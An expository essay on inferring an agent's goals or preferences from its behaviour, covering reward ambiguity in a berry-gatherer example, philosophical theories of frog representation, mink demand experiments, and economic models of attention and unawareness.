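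The closest published idea to the term w is what Skalse and colleagues call *S′-redistribution*, which moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the average over those outcomes fixed. If the observer describes the berry only as red and treats whether it is ripe or wax as chance, revealed after picking, then the step from the first reward to the second is an S′-redistribution. The arithmetic is the same, but S′-redistribution concerns chance that any agent would face, while w concerns a difference that already exists and that another agent might see.

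In tasks with many steps, a zero average within each class is no longer enough. An agent's history may tell it more than its current observation does, and its actions may change which states produce that observation. Suppose there is also a far grove where only 40% of the red berries are ripe. All red berries look alike, but the gatherer can choose which grove to visit. If ripe berries are worth 1 and wax ones nothing, the near grove is better. If anything red is worth 0.9, the groves are equally good, so the gatherer should go to whichever is closer. Two rewards that agree at a single bush can therefore lead the gatherer to different groves.

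In sequential tasks, it is enough for w to average to zero given each full history that the agent's possible policies could produce and each action it might then take. The expected addition at every step is then zero, so every policy keeps the same expected discounted total. The agent must also not observe the reward during the task, since it could tell from a payoff that differed between ripe and wax berries which kind it had picked. Shaping is still possible, because the potentials cancel along every path except for the one at the start, which the agent can't influence.

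The two berry rewards agree only for a particular mixture of berries. Suppose the ripe share at the bush falls to 40%. If ripe berries are worth 1 and wax ones are worth nothing, a red berry is now worth 0.4 on average, and picking it loses 0.1. If anything red is worth 0.9, picking still gains 0.4. A gatherer that learns from results will therefore stop picking under the first reward and keep picking under the second.

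This could happen without any new ability to recognise wax. Suppose the gatherer keeps a running estimate of what red berries are worth, starting at 0.9, and moves it a tenth of the way towards each new result. Under the first reward, the expected estimate after n further berries is 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.9ⁿ, which drops below the cost of picking at the sixteenth berry. The gatherer still can't tell one red berry from another by looking, but it does register after picking that some are worth 1 and others nothing, which lets its behaviour reveal which reward it has. An observer who could measure how much it valued picking at both shares would have two equations, 0.9x + 0.1y = 0.9 and 0.4x + 0.6y = 0.4, whose only solution is x = 1 and y = 0.

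A gatherer that cannot learn keeps picking red berries in either mixture of ripe and wax berries, whatever reward the observer assigns it. Changing the environment can resolve the ambiguity from shaping only if the agent works out a new best policy for each environment. This gatherer keeps its old policy, so no mixture will make its choices evidence for "ripe" over "red". The same holds for a language model whose policy is fixed when someone tries to recover its reward. As with the coin network, any evidence for "ripe" would have to come from how the gatherer acquired its habit.

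## Animals: a frog that strikes at pellets and a mink that pays for a pool

A hunting frog is much like the gatherer that cannot tell ripe berries from wax ones. It snaps at flies, but also at a lead pellet rolled past it. Biologists know a good deal about the nerves involved and something about how they evolved, so philosophers have long used the frog to ask whether such knowledge settles what an animal is trying to get.

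### What the frog's eye responds to

*What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues, 1959) describes recordings from single fibres in frogs' optic nerves. Earlier researchers had mostly flashed spots of light at the eye. Lettvin's team also wanted to show the frog things it might eat or flee from, so they used magnets to move objects over the inner surface of a metal hemisphere in front of the eye. They found four main kinds of fibre. One responds to sharp edges, another to moving edges and a third to dimming. The fourth kind, the *convexity detectors*, responds to small dark objects that move into view.

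A typical convexity detector covers a patch of the visual field about 7 degrees wide and responds most to an object about half that width. It does not respond to the straight edge of a large dark square, but it does respond if the square enters corner first. Objects paler than the background have almost no effect. The fibre did not respond when the researchers waved a colour photograph of grass and flowers in front of the eye. It responded strongly when they moved a fly-sized object across the photograph, but not when they fixed the object to the photograph and moved both together. They were tempted to call these fibres "bug perceivers".

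The frog's behaviour fits these findings. Lettvin and colleagues report that a frog will leap at anything the size of an insect or worm that moves like one, and that it "will starve to death surrounded by food if it is not moving". But they recorded from frogs held still on a cork platform, so the recordings don't show that the convexity detectors alone trigger the strike. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) mentions that frogs with damage to the thalamus, a structure deeper in the brain, try to catch the experimenter's hand and even their own limbs, so other parts of the brain must help select the target.

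### Flies, food or small dark things

An observer could say the frog is after flies, food, or small dark moving things. The table shows how to classify the same events under each goal.

| Event | Goal: flies | Goal: food | Goal: small dark moving things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strikes at a passing fly | Success | Success | Success |
| Strikes at a rolling pellet | Mistake | Mistake | Success |
| Strikes at a dangled scrap of dark meat | Mistake | Success | Success |
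| Ignores a motionless fly | Missed chance | Missed chance | Nothing missed |

Around a pond, all three goals lead to the same strikes, because nearly everything small, dark and moving is an insect that the frog can eat. A strike at a pellet doesn't show which goal the frog has either. The frog may want flies and mistake the pellet for one, or it may want anything small, dark and moving, which includes the pellet. As with Armstrong and Mindermann's planners and rewards, the observer can attribute any mismatch between a proposed goal and the frog's behaviour to the way the frog pursues that goal.

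Most of the philosophical debate is about what the frog's inner state represents, which is not quite the same as what the frog wants. The two are close in an animal this simple, because the state that registers the target also triggers the tongue strike. Ruth Millikan calls states that both describe the world and direct action "pushmi-pullyu representations".

The simplest theory, that a state represents whatever causes it, implies that the frog can never be wrong, because any pellet that triggers the state becomes part of what the state represents. Jerry Fodor called this the *disjunction problem*. If Joan mistakes a small fox for a cat, the theory implies that her thought was about "a cat or a small fox" all along, and so was true. A better theory has to distinguish the causes that a state represents from those that merely trigger it.

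### Dretske and Millikan

Fred Dretske began with the idea that a state *indicates* a condition if, in the right circumstances, the state guarantees that the condition holds. An indication can't be false, so to allow for false representations, he proposed that a state represents what it has the *function* of indicating. A state can fail to perform this function and still have it, just as a heart that fails to pump still has the function of pumping.

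Dretske described the difficulty of deciding what the tiny magnets in some ocean bacteria have the function of indicating. The magnets guide the bacteria along the earth's magnetic field, down into the oxygen-free sediment they need. Someone holding a bar magnet can lead the bacteria upwards to their death. In that case the magnets have failed if their function is to indicate oxygen-free sediment, but have worked perfectly if it is to indicate the direction of the local field. Evolution favoured bacteria that found the sediment by following the field, so it favoured both functions.

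In 1986 Dretske answered that an animal represents something definite only if it can learn new ways of detecting it. Suppose a frog could learn to strike at a buzz, then at a smell, and so on without limit. No fixed list of cues would cover everything that triggered its strike, and the cues would have in common that they came from insects. A frog with a fixed, inborn detector would represent nothing definite. The main objection is that the requirement denies definite content to all innate perception. Philosophers also dispute whether learning solves the problem, and even the cues of a frog that could keep learning would fit "flies" and "food" equally well. Dretske later seems to have dropped the requirement for content in general, although he kept it for the kind of content that explains behaviour.

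Millikan looks at how the rest of the animal uses the state. The frog's visual system produces a signal, and its prey-catching system responds to it. She asks what had to be true on the past occasions when this response helped frogs survive and breed. Food had to be there, so on her account the signal means that there is frog food here now, and a strike at a pellet is a mistake. This also deals with the difficulty about the bacteria, because frogs were nourished by the food, not by the light it reflected or its image on the retina.

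Critics reply that past success depended on too many conditions. A strike did a frog no good if the fly was infected or a crow was nearby, so the signal should mean "uninfected food with no crow about". Millikan answers that nothing reaching the frog's eye carries information about infections or crows, so the visual system can't have the function of signalling their absence. This restriction is sensible, but it makes content depend partly on what the animal can detect, and her theory was appealing because it made content depend on what the animal needed.

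Paul Pietroski invented a species, the kimu, to show how much what an animal needs can differ from what it detects. The kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that red things trigger and that they enjoy. Every morning, the kimu with the mutation climb the nearest hill to see the sunrise or some red flowers. This happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads only for that reason. On Millikan's theory, the state means that there are no snorf here, although a kimu may never have seen a snorf and might not recognise one. Pietroski points out that if someone planted a red flag among a crowd of snorf, the kimu would eagerly join them.

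Millikan accepts that the state represents the absence of snorf and says what a state represents can differ from what triggers it. Carolyn Price defends this reading by arguing that avoiding predators is a better reason to climb a hill than seeing red. But wanting to see red seems like a good enough reason, since people climb hills for the view. And an observer who knew only that the kimu wanted to avoid snorf would be surprised by what they did at the flag.

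David Papineau identifies a desire by its function, so he also has to choose which of its effects the desire is for. A desire for food leads to eating, then to absorbing nutrients, and eventually to more offspring, and evolution favoured the whole chain. Papineau picks the most immediate effect that belongs to the desire itself and not to some other part of the animal. That excludes nutrients and offspring, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports disagreement about whether it leaves only one answer.

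### Neander and Fodor

Karen Neander also relies on evolutionary history but reaches a different conclusion. Evolution can favour a visual system only for sensitivities that earlier versions of it had, and no frog's eye has ever been sensitive to nutritional value. The frog's visual system evolved to respond to a combination of visible features, so its state represents something small, dark and moving. By the same argument, the kimu represent red. Neander adds that the system evolved to respond to light on the retina as a means of responding to the object, not the other way round, so its state represents the object rather than the light.

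The usual objection is that, on this view, a frog that strikes at a pellet has made no mistake. Neander replies that mistakes are still possible, for example when a brain-damaged frog responds to a large, looming hand as if it were small prey. Another argument for her view comes from vision science, which generally assumes that the visual system works out an object's surface features before anything deeper, such as whether it is edible. Schulte's *How Frogs See the World* (2012) proposes using evidence of this kind, instead of intuitions about frogs, to test theories of content. This seems the right way to find out what the frog's visual system represents. It is less useful for finding out what the whole frog wants, which also depends on states outside the visual system, such as hunger.

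Fodor denied that evolutionary history could settle whether a frog is after flies or small dark moving things. If all the small dark moving things around a pond are flies, a frog built to catch either would eat the same meals and leave the same number of descendants. Artiga's *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* traces this objection to Fodor's 1990 work and cites more than a dozen philosophers who have tried to answer it.

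*On Several Misuses of Sober's Selection for/Selection of Distinction* (Artiga, 2011) reports that the most common answer borrows a distinction from the philosopher Elliott Sober. Imagine a sieve that lets only small balls through, where all the small balls are green. The sieve selects green balls, but it selects them *for* being small, since a large green ball would not get through. Similarly, perhaps evolution selected the frog's detector for catching food, and the food merely happened to be small and dark. But responding to small dark things helped frogs catch food, whereas being green doesn't help a ball get through the sieve. Evolution therefore seems to have selected the detector both for catching food and for responding to small dark things, so the distinction does little to help us choose between them.

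Fodor's own theory determines what a state is about by which of its causes depend on which others, without using history. Flies trigger the frog's state because they are small, dark and moving. If all flies turned white, they would stop triggering it, but pellets would still do so. If the frog stopped responding to small dark moving things, neither would trigger it. The link with flies therefore depends on the link with small dark things, and not the reverse, so the state is about small dark things. Fodor accepted that a frog that snaps at a pellet has made no mistake. One objection is that, by the same test, the state may instead be about a pattern on the retina, since small dark things trigger the state only by casting that pattern, and an experimenter could produce it with no object there.

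Frances Egan, commenting on the blog post *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, doubts that any informational or function-based theory picks out content as precise as people usually attribute to mental representations.

None of these theories can be applied using the frog's natural behaviour alone. Fodor's comes closest, because a researcher could offer white flies, still flies and pellets and record the strikes, though working out which causal link depends on which also takes some knowledge of the mechanism. Neander's requires knowing both the mechanism and its evolutionary history, Millikan's requires knowing what past strikes achieved, and Dretske's requires knowing the history of the species or of what the individual learned. On any of the history-based theories, two frogs with identical nerves but different ancestors could therefore have different goals, and no experiment on the living frogs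 would reveal the difference. Rama (2024), in *The Phylogeny Fallacy and Teleosemantics*, examines whether such theories wrongly use evolution to explain how an animal works now. Knowing the mechanism is enough to predict the next strike, but the history matters if the observer wants to call that strike a mistake.

"Small dark moving thing" best captures the target as the frog itself would describe it, since that is roughly the class its eye registers. "Food" is a de re description, based on what the strike achieves. Further experiments on the whole animal could strengthen the case for "food". If a frog swallowed flies but spat out pellets, and stopped striking at either once its stomach was full, that would be evidence that the strike serves hunger, regardless of what the eye can register.

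### Mink and weighted doors

An animal that can try an option and then decide whether to return to it gives an observer much better evidence. Mason, Cooper and Clarebrough (2001), in *Frustrations of fur-farmed mink*, tested mink in this way to investigate a dispute about fur farms. Wild mink patrol long territories, use several nests, and dive for prey. Farmed mink live in wire cages about 90 cm long with a nest box, food and drinking water. Opponents of the farms say that living this way frustrates the animals, while defenders reply that the mink are healthy and breed well.

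A manuscript of the paper, *The welfare of fur-farmed mink*, describes the design. Eight male and eight female mink each lived alone in a farm cage connected to seven compartments. Six of these contained, respectively, a pool of water 20 cm deep, a raised platform, objects such as traffic cones that changed daily, another nest site made of hay, toys, and a plastic tunnel. The seventh was empty. To enter a compartment, the mink had to push open a weighted door. The researchers set the weights at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 and 1.25 kg, for seven days each, and recorded every visit automatically.

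The researchers used four measures of value. *Total expenditure* is the total weight an animal pushes over the whole experiment, and *reservation price* is the heaviest door it will open. *Consumer surplus* is the area under a graph of visits against price (here, the door's weight), which economists use to estimate how much a buyer gains from a purchase. *Elasticity* measures how sharply visits fall as the price rises. If doubling the price from 0.5 to 1 kg cuts a mink's weekly visits from 20 to 16 for the pool and from 20 to 5 for the toys, the elasticity is log(16/20)/log 2 = −0.32 for the pool and log(5/20)/log 2 = −2 for the toys. Demand for the pool is *inelastic*, like people's demand for bread, meaning that the price has little effect on it.

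In the real experiment, the pool came first on all four measures. Science News' *Consumer survey* reported that the mink pushed 17% more weight in total to reach the pool than to reach the hay, the second most popular choice.

The researchers then blocked access to the pool, the hay nest, the empty compartment or the food for 24 hours at a time, and measured the stress hormone cortisol in the urine of 14 mink. Cortisol rose by about 50% when the mink had no food and 34% when they had no pool, but did not rise when they lost the nest or the empty compartment. This makes it unlikely that the mink were upset just by finding a door shut. The researchers describe the responses to losing the pool and losing food as indistinguishable, but the test statistic they report for the difference, 2.47, would normally count as significant with 14 animals. Either the statistic or the conclusion must be wrong,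 so the comparison with hunger is weak.

Vinke, Hansen and colleagues (2008) reviewed this experiment and later studies in *To swim or not to swim*, a review funded by two fur-trade bodies. Jonathan Cooper, who worked on the original experiment, was one of the reviewers. They suggest that mink that like to drink from the pool may have drunk less when it was shut, and that drinking less could also raise cortisol. In a later study by Warburton and Mason, mink scrabbled to get back to a blocked pool but showed no significant hormonal response. Korhonen and colleagues did find a rise, strongest in the second week. The stress result has some support, but it is less secure than the finding that mink will work for a pool.

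### What the ranking leaves open

A mink can take part in such an experiment without a concept of swimming or the human concept of a pool. It only has to connect a door with what it found behind it last time. Its choices show how it ranks the compartments, but labels such as "pool" come from the observer. "Mink value the pool" is therefore a de re report, and a safe one, because it redescribes a preference that the mink has shown through its own efforts. It does not specify what the mink values about the pool.

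Mark Bell's thesis *Animal Minds* (2004) describes how a British government committee recommended thick wire for the floors of hens' cages, assuming that thin wire would hurt their feet. Hughes and Black let hens choose, and the hens spent most of their time on the thin mesh. Nobody knew why until someone photographed the hens' feet from below and saw that the thin mesh, which had more strands, spread their weight over more points. The hens' choices had ranked the two floors correctly before anyone knew which feature mattered, but an observer who labelled this a preference for thin wire might have built a floor from a few thin strands, which would have been worse than either.

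A pool offers a mink several things at once. Suppose, as a simplification, that their values add up, so that the value of the pool is

V(pool) = space + drinking + everything else.

How hard mink work to reach a pool shows only its total value to them, but other experiments can measure or remove one part of that value at a time. Mink placed little value on extra space, as measured by how hard they worked to reach an empty compartment. In another experiment, they had a bowl of water they could reach without effort, so they didn't need the pool for drinking, but they still worked to reach the pool. They also didn't seem to want it for cooling off, since they didn't swim more in hot weather.

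Another possibility was that mink value the pool for exercise. Hansen and Jensen found that mink's demand for a running wheel was about as inelastic as their demand for the pool. If the wheel and the pool served the same want, mink with free use of the wheel should have used it more when the pool took more work to reach, just as people drink more tea when coffee is expensive, but they did not. They also used the wheel throughout their active hours, but went to the pool mainly in the morning, when the keepers refilled it and fed them. Vinke and colleagues conclude that the pool's appeal is probably related to foraging. Wild mink look for prey by dipping their heads under the surface, and captive mink often do this too. But several features could make the pool good for foraging, such as having a bank to explore or being able to look under water. Testing each feature would take another experiment,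 and researchers can test only the features they think of.

Individual mink also differ. All 16 in the original experiment used the pool, but in a study by Skovgaard and colleagues, 14 of 40 mink with free access to water never got in. In two studies, mink were in or near the water in only 1.4% of observations, which shows that time alone can be a poor guide to how much an animal values something.

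Even the numbers on a demand curve depend partly on the experimenter's choices. In a study that Bell describes, Matthews and Ladewig made pigs press a panel up to 30 times for either 27 grams of food or 20 seconds with a familiar pig. The pigs kept pressing for food but largely stopped doing so for company. They may have cared less about company, or 20 seconds may have been too short to be worth much. Similarly, an earlier study found that mink visited a pool less often as it became harder to reach but swam more on each visit, so counting visits exaggerated the fall in demand.

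### Options an animal can return to

These mink had grown up in farm conditions, and their ancestors had been bred in captivity for over 70 generations. A mink that has never met a pool presumably has no preference about pools as such. The researchers gave the mink the missing concept by letting it explore a pool, and then measured what it wanted. The experiment therefore comes close to measuring an informed preference. It also avoids the difficulty that arose with newborn babies, because a mink that has learned about pools is still recognisably the same mink.

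However, exploring the pool may have created the preference instead of revealing it. Mason and colleagues thought that farmed mink had kept a motivation to swim. Vinke and colleagues think it more likely that the pool produces its own motivation, much as a running wheel does for rodents. They found no consistent sign that mink miss a pool they have never had, such as more repetitive pacing or greater excitement before a reward, whereas mink that lose a pool they have used do show signs of stress. Demand curves can't settle this, because every mink that works to reach a pool already knows what one is like. The question matters to farmers because, if Vinke and colleagues are right, a mink that never encounters a pool may not suffer from lacking one.

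The method therefore works only for options that an animal can encounter, leave and return to. Even in the simplest tests, in which an animal chooses between the two arms of a T-shaped maze, Bell notes that it first learns what each arm contains. Continued life can't be one of these options, because a mink can't experience its own death and then push a heavier door to avoid it. A mink will flee a predator or struggle for air, but fear and discomfort are enough to explain that. So consumer-demand tests can't provide the evidence that Tooley's argument requires about a concept of continued existence.

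Bell describes an experiment, designed for another purpose, in which A. P. Silverman kept mice and hamsters in glass cylinders and piped in cigarette smoke through a tube. Many of the animals plugged the tube with their faeces, and some suffocated because it was also their only air supply. Their behaviour is good evidence that they wanted the smoke to stop, but nothing in their experience had told them that blocking the tube could kill them. An observer who listed the options as smoke and death would therefore wrongly conclude that they preferred death.

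## A shopper who has never heard of the product

The mink had explored what lay behind each door before the researchers measured how hard the animals would push it, but people often choose without knowing everything on offer. Economists have traditionally ignored this, following Paul Samuelson's 1938 rule that someone who chooses x when y is available prefers x to y. By this rule, a shopper who buys yoghurt in a shop that also stocks kefir, a fermented milk drink, prefers yoghurt to kefir, even if she has never heard of kefir.

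The inference is sound only if she considered the kefir. In *Revealed Attention*, Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay (2011) give the example of someone who reads only the first page of search results and picks the best item on it. She might have liked an item on the second page more, so her choice doesn't show how she ranks the two. If an observer allows for any pattern of attention, every set of choices fits every preference, because the shopper may have ignored everything except what she took.

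Samuelson's rule also assumes that the chooser sees the options as the observer does. Rubinstein and Salant (2008), in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, imagine someone who receives the files of two job candidates, A and B, in alphabetical order and chooses A. An observer concludes that she prefers A. But she never reads the files and likes to take the one on top, so her choice depends on the files' positions and not on the candidates. The observer could discover the mistake by reversing the pile, but would first have to suspect that the order mattered.

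### Which goods she noticed

To repair the rule, Masatlioglu and colleagues add an assumption about attention. Let S be the set of goods on the shelf and Γ(S) the goods the shopper notices, from which she takes her favourite. They call Γ an *attention filter* if removing a good she hasn't noticed leaves what she notices unchanged:

Γ(S) = Γ(S without y) whenever y is not in Γ(S).

A shopper who doesn't know the kefir is there can't react to its removal. The assumption also holds for a shopper who looks only at the three cheapest goods, because removing the fourth cheapest doesn't change which three those are.

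Now suppose she takes x from a shelf, but takes something else once y has gone. Since x is still there, she would have taken it again if she had noticed the same goods. She must now be noticing different goods, which means she had noticed y. She noticed both and took x, so she prefers x to y.

If removing y never moves her choice away from x, the observer can't directly infer that she prefers x to y, because she may like y better and have overlooked it every time. Masatlioglu and colleagues prove that the only other way to infer this preference from her choices is to chain direct inferences. For example, if she prefers x to z and z to y, she prefers x to y.

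A shop sells yoghurt (x), milk (y) and kefir (z). The table shows what one shopper takes from each shelf and two explanations that fit those choices.

| On the shelf | She takes | What she notices if she ranks kefir > yoghurt > milk | What she notices if she ranks yoghurt > milk > kefir |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoghurt, milk, kefir | Yoghurt | Yoghurt, milk | All three |
| Yoghurt, milk | Yoghurt | Both | Both |
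| Milk, kefir | Milk | Milk | Both |
| Yoghurt, kefir | Kefir | Both | Kefir |

Samuelson's rule gives a contradiction here, since she takes yoghurt over milk, milk over kefir and kefir over yoghurt. Under the attention filter, her choices establish only that she prefers yoghurt to milk. Removing the milk from the full shelf changes her choice from yoghurt to kefir, so she must have noticed the milk when she chose yoghurt. Removing any other good she left behind, from the full shelf or a shelf of two, doesn't change her choice. Kefir can therefore be her favourite, as in the third column, or her least favourite, as in the fourth. It can also rank between the other two, if she overlooks the kefir when only milk is beside it and the yoghurt when only kefir is.

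The method can also correct an observer misled by regular behaviour. Masatlioglu and colleagues describe a shopper who visits only a supermarket's first aisle, which holds two products. Suppose the products are muesli, oats, bran flakes and granola. The shop puts muesli and oats in the first aisle whenever it has them, and granola only if there is space left. It never puts muesli and bran flakes in the same aisle. When everything is in stock, she buys oats. When the muesli runs out, bran flakes take its place and she buys those. When the oats run out too, granola takes their place and she buys that.

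The shopper stopped choosing oats when the muesli was removed, so she prefers oats to muesli. She stopped choosing bran flakes when the oats were removed, so she prefers bran flakes to oats. She therefore prefers bran flakes to muesli. But the economists Bernheim and Rangel proposed a cautious rule under which muesli is better for her than bran flakes, because she never buys bran flakes when muesli is in stock and buys muesli when the shop has only those two.

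The inference can fail if the assumption about attention is wrong. Some shoppers notice more of a shelf when it is less cluttered. If a jar that such a shopper hadn't noticed were removed, she might notice the kefir and switch to it. Her switch would then wrongly suggest that she had noticed the jar and ranked it below her earlier choice. Masatlioglu and colleagues studied shoppers of this kind in separate work with Juan Lleras.

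The method reveals none of the shopper's preferences when her choices are perfectly consistent. If removing a good she didn't take never changes her choice, she may have compared everything on the shelf or noticed only what she took. Samuelson's rule would give a complete ranking here, but only because it assumes she compared everything.

A good that the shopper has never heard of, and so never notices beside other goods, doesn't enter the ranking, because she never takes it when anything else is available and removing it never changes her choice. Masatlioglu and colleagues suggest supplementing choices with evidence such as eye-tracking, which could show that she looked at the kefir. But she could look at the bottle without having any idea what was in it.

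### An event she has never conceived

A shopper who has never heard of kefir is in a different position from one who doubts that the shop sells it. Economists call having no conception of an option or event *unawareness*, and distinguish it from uncertainty. In *Awareness-Dependent Subjective Expected Utility*, Schipper (2012) shows that being unaware of something and believing it has probability zero lead to different choices.

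His example is someone buying a firm that may face a costly lawsuit. The buyer bears the cost under contract 1, and the seller bears it under contracts 2 and 3. Under contract 3, the buyer also pays the seller extra if there is no lawsuit. The table gives each kind of buyer's expected payoff if the lawsuit would cost 20 and the extra payment is also 20.

| Buyer | Contract 1 | Contract 2 | Contract 3 |
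|---|---|---|---|
| Is sure there will be no lawsuit | 100 | 100 | 80 |
| Thinks a lawsuit 10% likely | 98 | 100 | 82 |
| Is sure there will be a lawsuit | 80 | 100 | 100 |
| Has never thought of a lawsuit | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Only the buyer who has never thought of a lawsuit is indifferent between all three contracts, because she has missed the clauses that distinguish them. A buyer who knew that a lawsuit was possible would be indifferent only if she gave probability zero both to a lawsuit and to no lawsuit.

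Schipper's general test uses the idea of a *null* event. Write f_E g for an arrangement that pays what f pays if the event E happens and what g pays otherwise. E is null for someone if changing what she gets in E never matters to her, so that

f_E g ~ h_E g for all f, g and h,

where ~ means that she is indifferent. If she gives E probability zero, then E is null but its negation, not-E, is not. If she is unaware of E, then both E and not-E are null.

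In ordinary probability theory, E and not-E cover every possibility, so they can't both be null for anyone who prefers one option to another. Schipper avoids the contradiction by describing the world in several vocabularies, some richer than others. "No lawsuit" covers only the states described in a vocabulary that includes lawsuits. A buyer who has never thought of lawsuits reasons with a state whose description doesn't mention them. That state belongs to neither event, so the probability she gives to a lawsuit is undefined rather than zero.

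Schipper's test can also distinguish a missing concept from indifference, because the contracts make money depend on the lawsuit. Someone who knew about lawsuits but didn't mind them would still care about that money. Moving the coin in the platform game can't make this distinction, because no outcome the network is known to prefer depends on whether it can detect the coin.

Presenting the contracts may destroy the unawareness that the observer wants to detect, because a buyer who reads a clause about lawsuits has now heard of them. Schipper discusses how someone might choose f over g, then g over h, and then h over f, because reading h alerted her to something. If she is otherwise consistent, she will now choose g over f, reversing her first choice. A single cycle like this suggests that she became aware of something, but without further assumptions it doesn't show what. The experimenter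 also can't repeat the test with her earlier state of mind, since nobody knows how to reliably make a person unaware of something again.

### When a new outcome turns up

People become aware of new things, so an observer might hope to predict how their preferences and beliefs will change. Ordinary Bayesian updating describes how beliefs change when possibilities are ruled out. For example, someone who learns that a hidden card isn't a spade rules out the spades and keeps the relative likelihoods of the other cards. Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, study the opposite case, in which new possibilities appear.

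Suppose our shopper buys an allergy tablet and thinks that it will either work, with probability 0.6, or fail, with probability 0.4. She then learns of a third outcome that she had never imagined: the tablet may turn her tongue blue, which she regards as neither working nor failing. If she gives this a probability of 0.2, the other two outcomes must share the remaining 0.8. Under reverse Bayesianism, they keep their old ratio of 3 to 2, so she now thinks that the tablet will work with probability 0.48 and fail with probability 0.32. In general, if π₀ gives her probabilities before the discovery and π₁ gives them afterwards, then for any two old states s and s′,

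π₁(s)/π₁(s′) = π₀(s)/π₀(s′).

With two kinds of tablet and two possible outcomes for each, there are 2² = 4 states, one for each combination of results. A third possible outcome makes 3² = 9. The four old states keep their relative likelihoods, and she divides whatever probability she takes from them among the five new ones.

This rule follows from assuming that a discovery doesn't change how she ranks bets that differ only in the old states. If she cares only about average winnings, then before the discovery she was indifferent between a bet paying £4 if the tablet works and one paying £6 if it fails, since both were worth £2.40. Afterwards both are worth £1.92, so she is still indifferent.

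The rule is less plausible when the discovery is also evidence about the old outcomes. If she learned about blue tongues from a report that the factory had been mixing up its ingredients, she might reasonably think failure had become more likely relative to success.

Karni and Vierø also assume that learning of a new outcome doesn't change how she ranks gambles with known odds over the old ones. Their later paper, *Awareness of Unawareness* (2016), cites two experiments that tested this. Ma and Schipper could not reject the assumption. Mengel, Tsakas and Vostroknutov found that participants' attitudes to risk changed after they faced a situation whose possibilities they didn't fully know. Ma and Schipper suspect that these participants still expected surprises, in which case the experiment may have measured their feelings about the unknown instead of their attitude to risk.

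Reverse Bayesianism doesn't determine how much probability the new outcome receives or how much the shopper will like or dislike it. It also describes someone who never learns to expect surprises. Vierø (2021) notes in *An intertemporal model of growing awareness* that the person in the original model always acts as if she is already aware of everything.

### Knowing that something is missing

Most people have been surprised often enough to expect more surprises. In *Awareness of Unawareness*, Karni and Vierø therefore add a catch-all outcome, "none of the above", to the person's list of possible outcomes. It might stand for one undiscovered outcome, for many or for none. They then show how her choices can reveal how likely she thinks the catch-all outcome is and how she feels about it.

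Suppose she is choosing between the familiar tablet, which she now thinks has a 60% chance of working and a 40% chance of failing, and a newly approved one. She gives the new tablet a 65% chance of working, a 25% chance of failing and a 10% chance of doing something nobody has heard of. An observer could measure the last figure by offering her a prize if such an effect occurs, and finding the lottery for the same prize that she considers equally good. If that lottery has a 10% chance of winning, she gives the effect a probability of 10%.

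Suppose a tablet that works is worth 1 to her, one that fails is worth 0, and the unknown is worth v. The familiar tablet is then worth 0.6, and the new one is worth 0.65 + 0.1v. If she takes the familiar tablet, v must be at most −0.5, so she considers the unknown much worse than a tablet that fails. Someone who found the unknown exciting might have a v above 1, and would then take the new tablet even if its record were somewhat worse.

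The observer can't find v by offering her the unknown for certain, because that offer can't be kept if there is nothing new to discover. Karni and Vierø allow an arrangement to deliver "whatever new effect turns up" only in states where one turns up.

They also describe choices that would show that she has something unlisted in mind. She thinks the new tablet has a 65% chance of working and the familiar one 60%, so if she were offered a prize for naming a tablet that works, she would name the new one. But when she chooses a tablet to take, she picks the familiar one. If she considered only working and failing, she should take the tablet she thinks more likely to work, so she must have some further possibility in mind. This shows awareness of unawareness only if the observer's list of outcomes is as complete as hers, since she may simply know that the new tablet tastes foul.

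When she discovers a new effect, the old outcomes keep their relative likelihoods, but the chance she gives to further surprises may rise, fall or stay the same. Suppose she discovers the blue tongue, gives it a probability of 0.08 and still leaves 0.1 for anything else. Working and failing then share 0.82 in their old ratio of 65 to 25, which gives about 0.59 and 0.23. Karni and Vierø suggest that exploring the Earth left fewer unknown regions to worry about, whereas discovering the structure of DNA made people realise how much more there was to learn.

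Piermont (2017), in *Introspective Unawareness and Observable Choice*, looks for signs of awareness of unawareness without introducing the person to any new concept. His example is Hal, whose mother will buy him a phone in six months. Hal can leave her a plan as detailed as he likes, such as buying one phone if its price falls and another if it doesn't. If he is uncertain only about prices and features, some plan will match every choice he would have made himself. But if he suspects there may be a phone he has never heard of, he can't include it in the plan, and he may be willing to pay to postpone the decision.

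Piermont's observer has Hal write his own plan instead of giving him a list of phones. Hal also names the payment he would need to commit to the plan. The observer then draws an amount at random. If it is at least as much as Hal asked for, Hal receives it and must follow the plan. Otherwise he stays free to choose later. The payment he names affects only whether he commits, not how much he receives if he does, so he has no reason to misstate it. In Piermont's model, if Hal demands a positive payment for even his best plan, he knows that he may be unaware of something. In practice, Hal might also want compensation for the trouble of planning for every price, which the model leaves out.

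Using a single value v for everything unknown is also too crude. In *Lost in objective translation*, Vierø (2022) imagines two vaccines that differ only in name. Someone expects benefits she has never heard of from one and harms she has never heard of from the other, so she would take the first vaccine over none, but would choose no vaccine over the second. An observer who recorded both as "vaccine" would conclude that she preferred a vaccine to none and none to a vaccine. Vierø removes the contradiction by letting the value of the unknown depend on which option leads to it and in which circumstances.

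An observer can test whether a shopper has more than one kind of unknown in mind by offering her two options with the same known outcomes in every state except one, where both lead to something unknown. If she prefers one option, she must have more than one kind in mind. But Vierø shows that choices can't reveal how many. Someone who imagines a terrible surprise, a middling one and a wonderful one can choose exactly like someone who imagines only the terrible and wonderful ones, because she values the middling surprise the same as some gamble between the other two.

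### How many choices the theorems require

These results assume records of choice that no shop could supply.

| Result | What the observer must know |
|---|---|
| Ranking from attention filters | What she takes from every possible selection of the goods, while her tastes and habits of attention stay the same |
| Test for unawareness of an event | How she ranks every arrangement whose payoffs could depend on the event, including lotteries |
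| Reverse Bayesianism | How she ranks every assignment of lotteries over known outcomes to states, both before and after the discovery |
| Attitude to the unknown | How she ranks every lottery over assignments of outcomes to states, including those that pay "whatever turns up" |
| Refusal of every plan | One plan that may depend on anything she can describe, and the payment she needs to commit to it |

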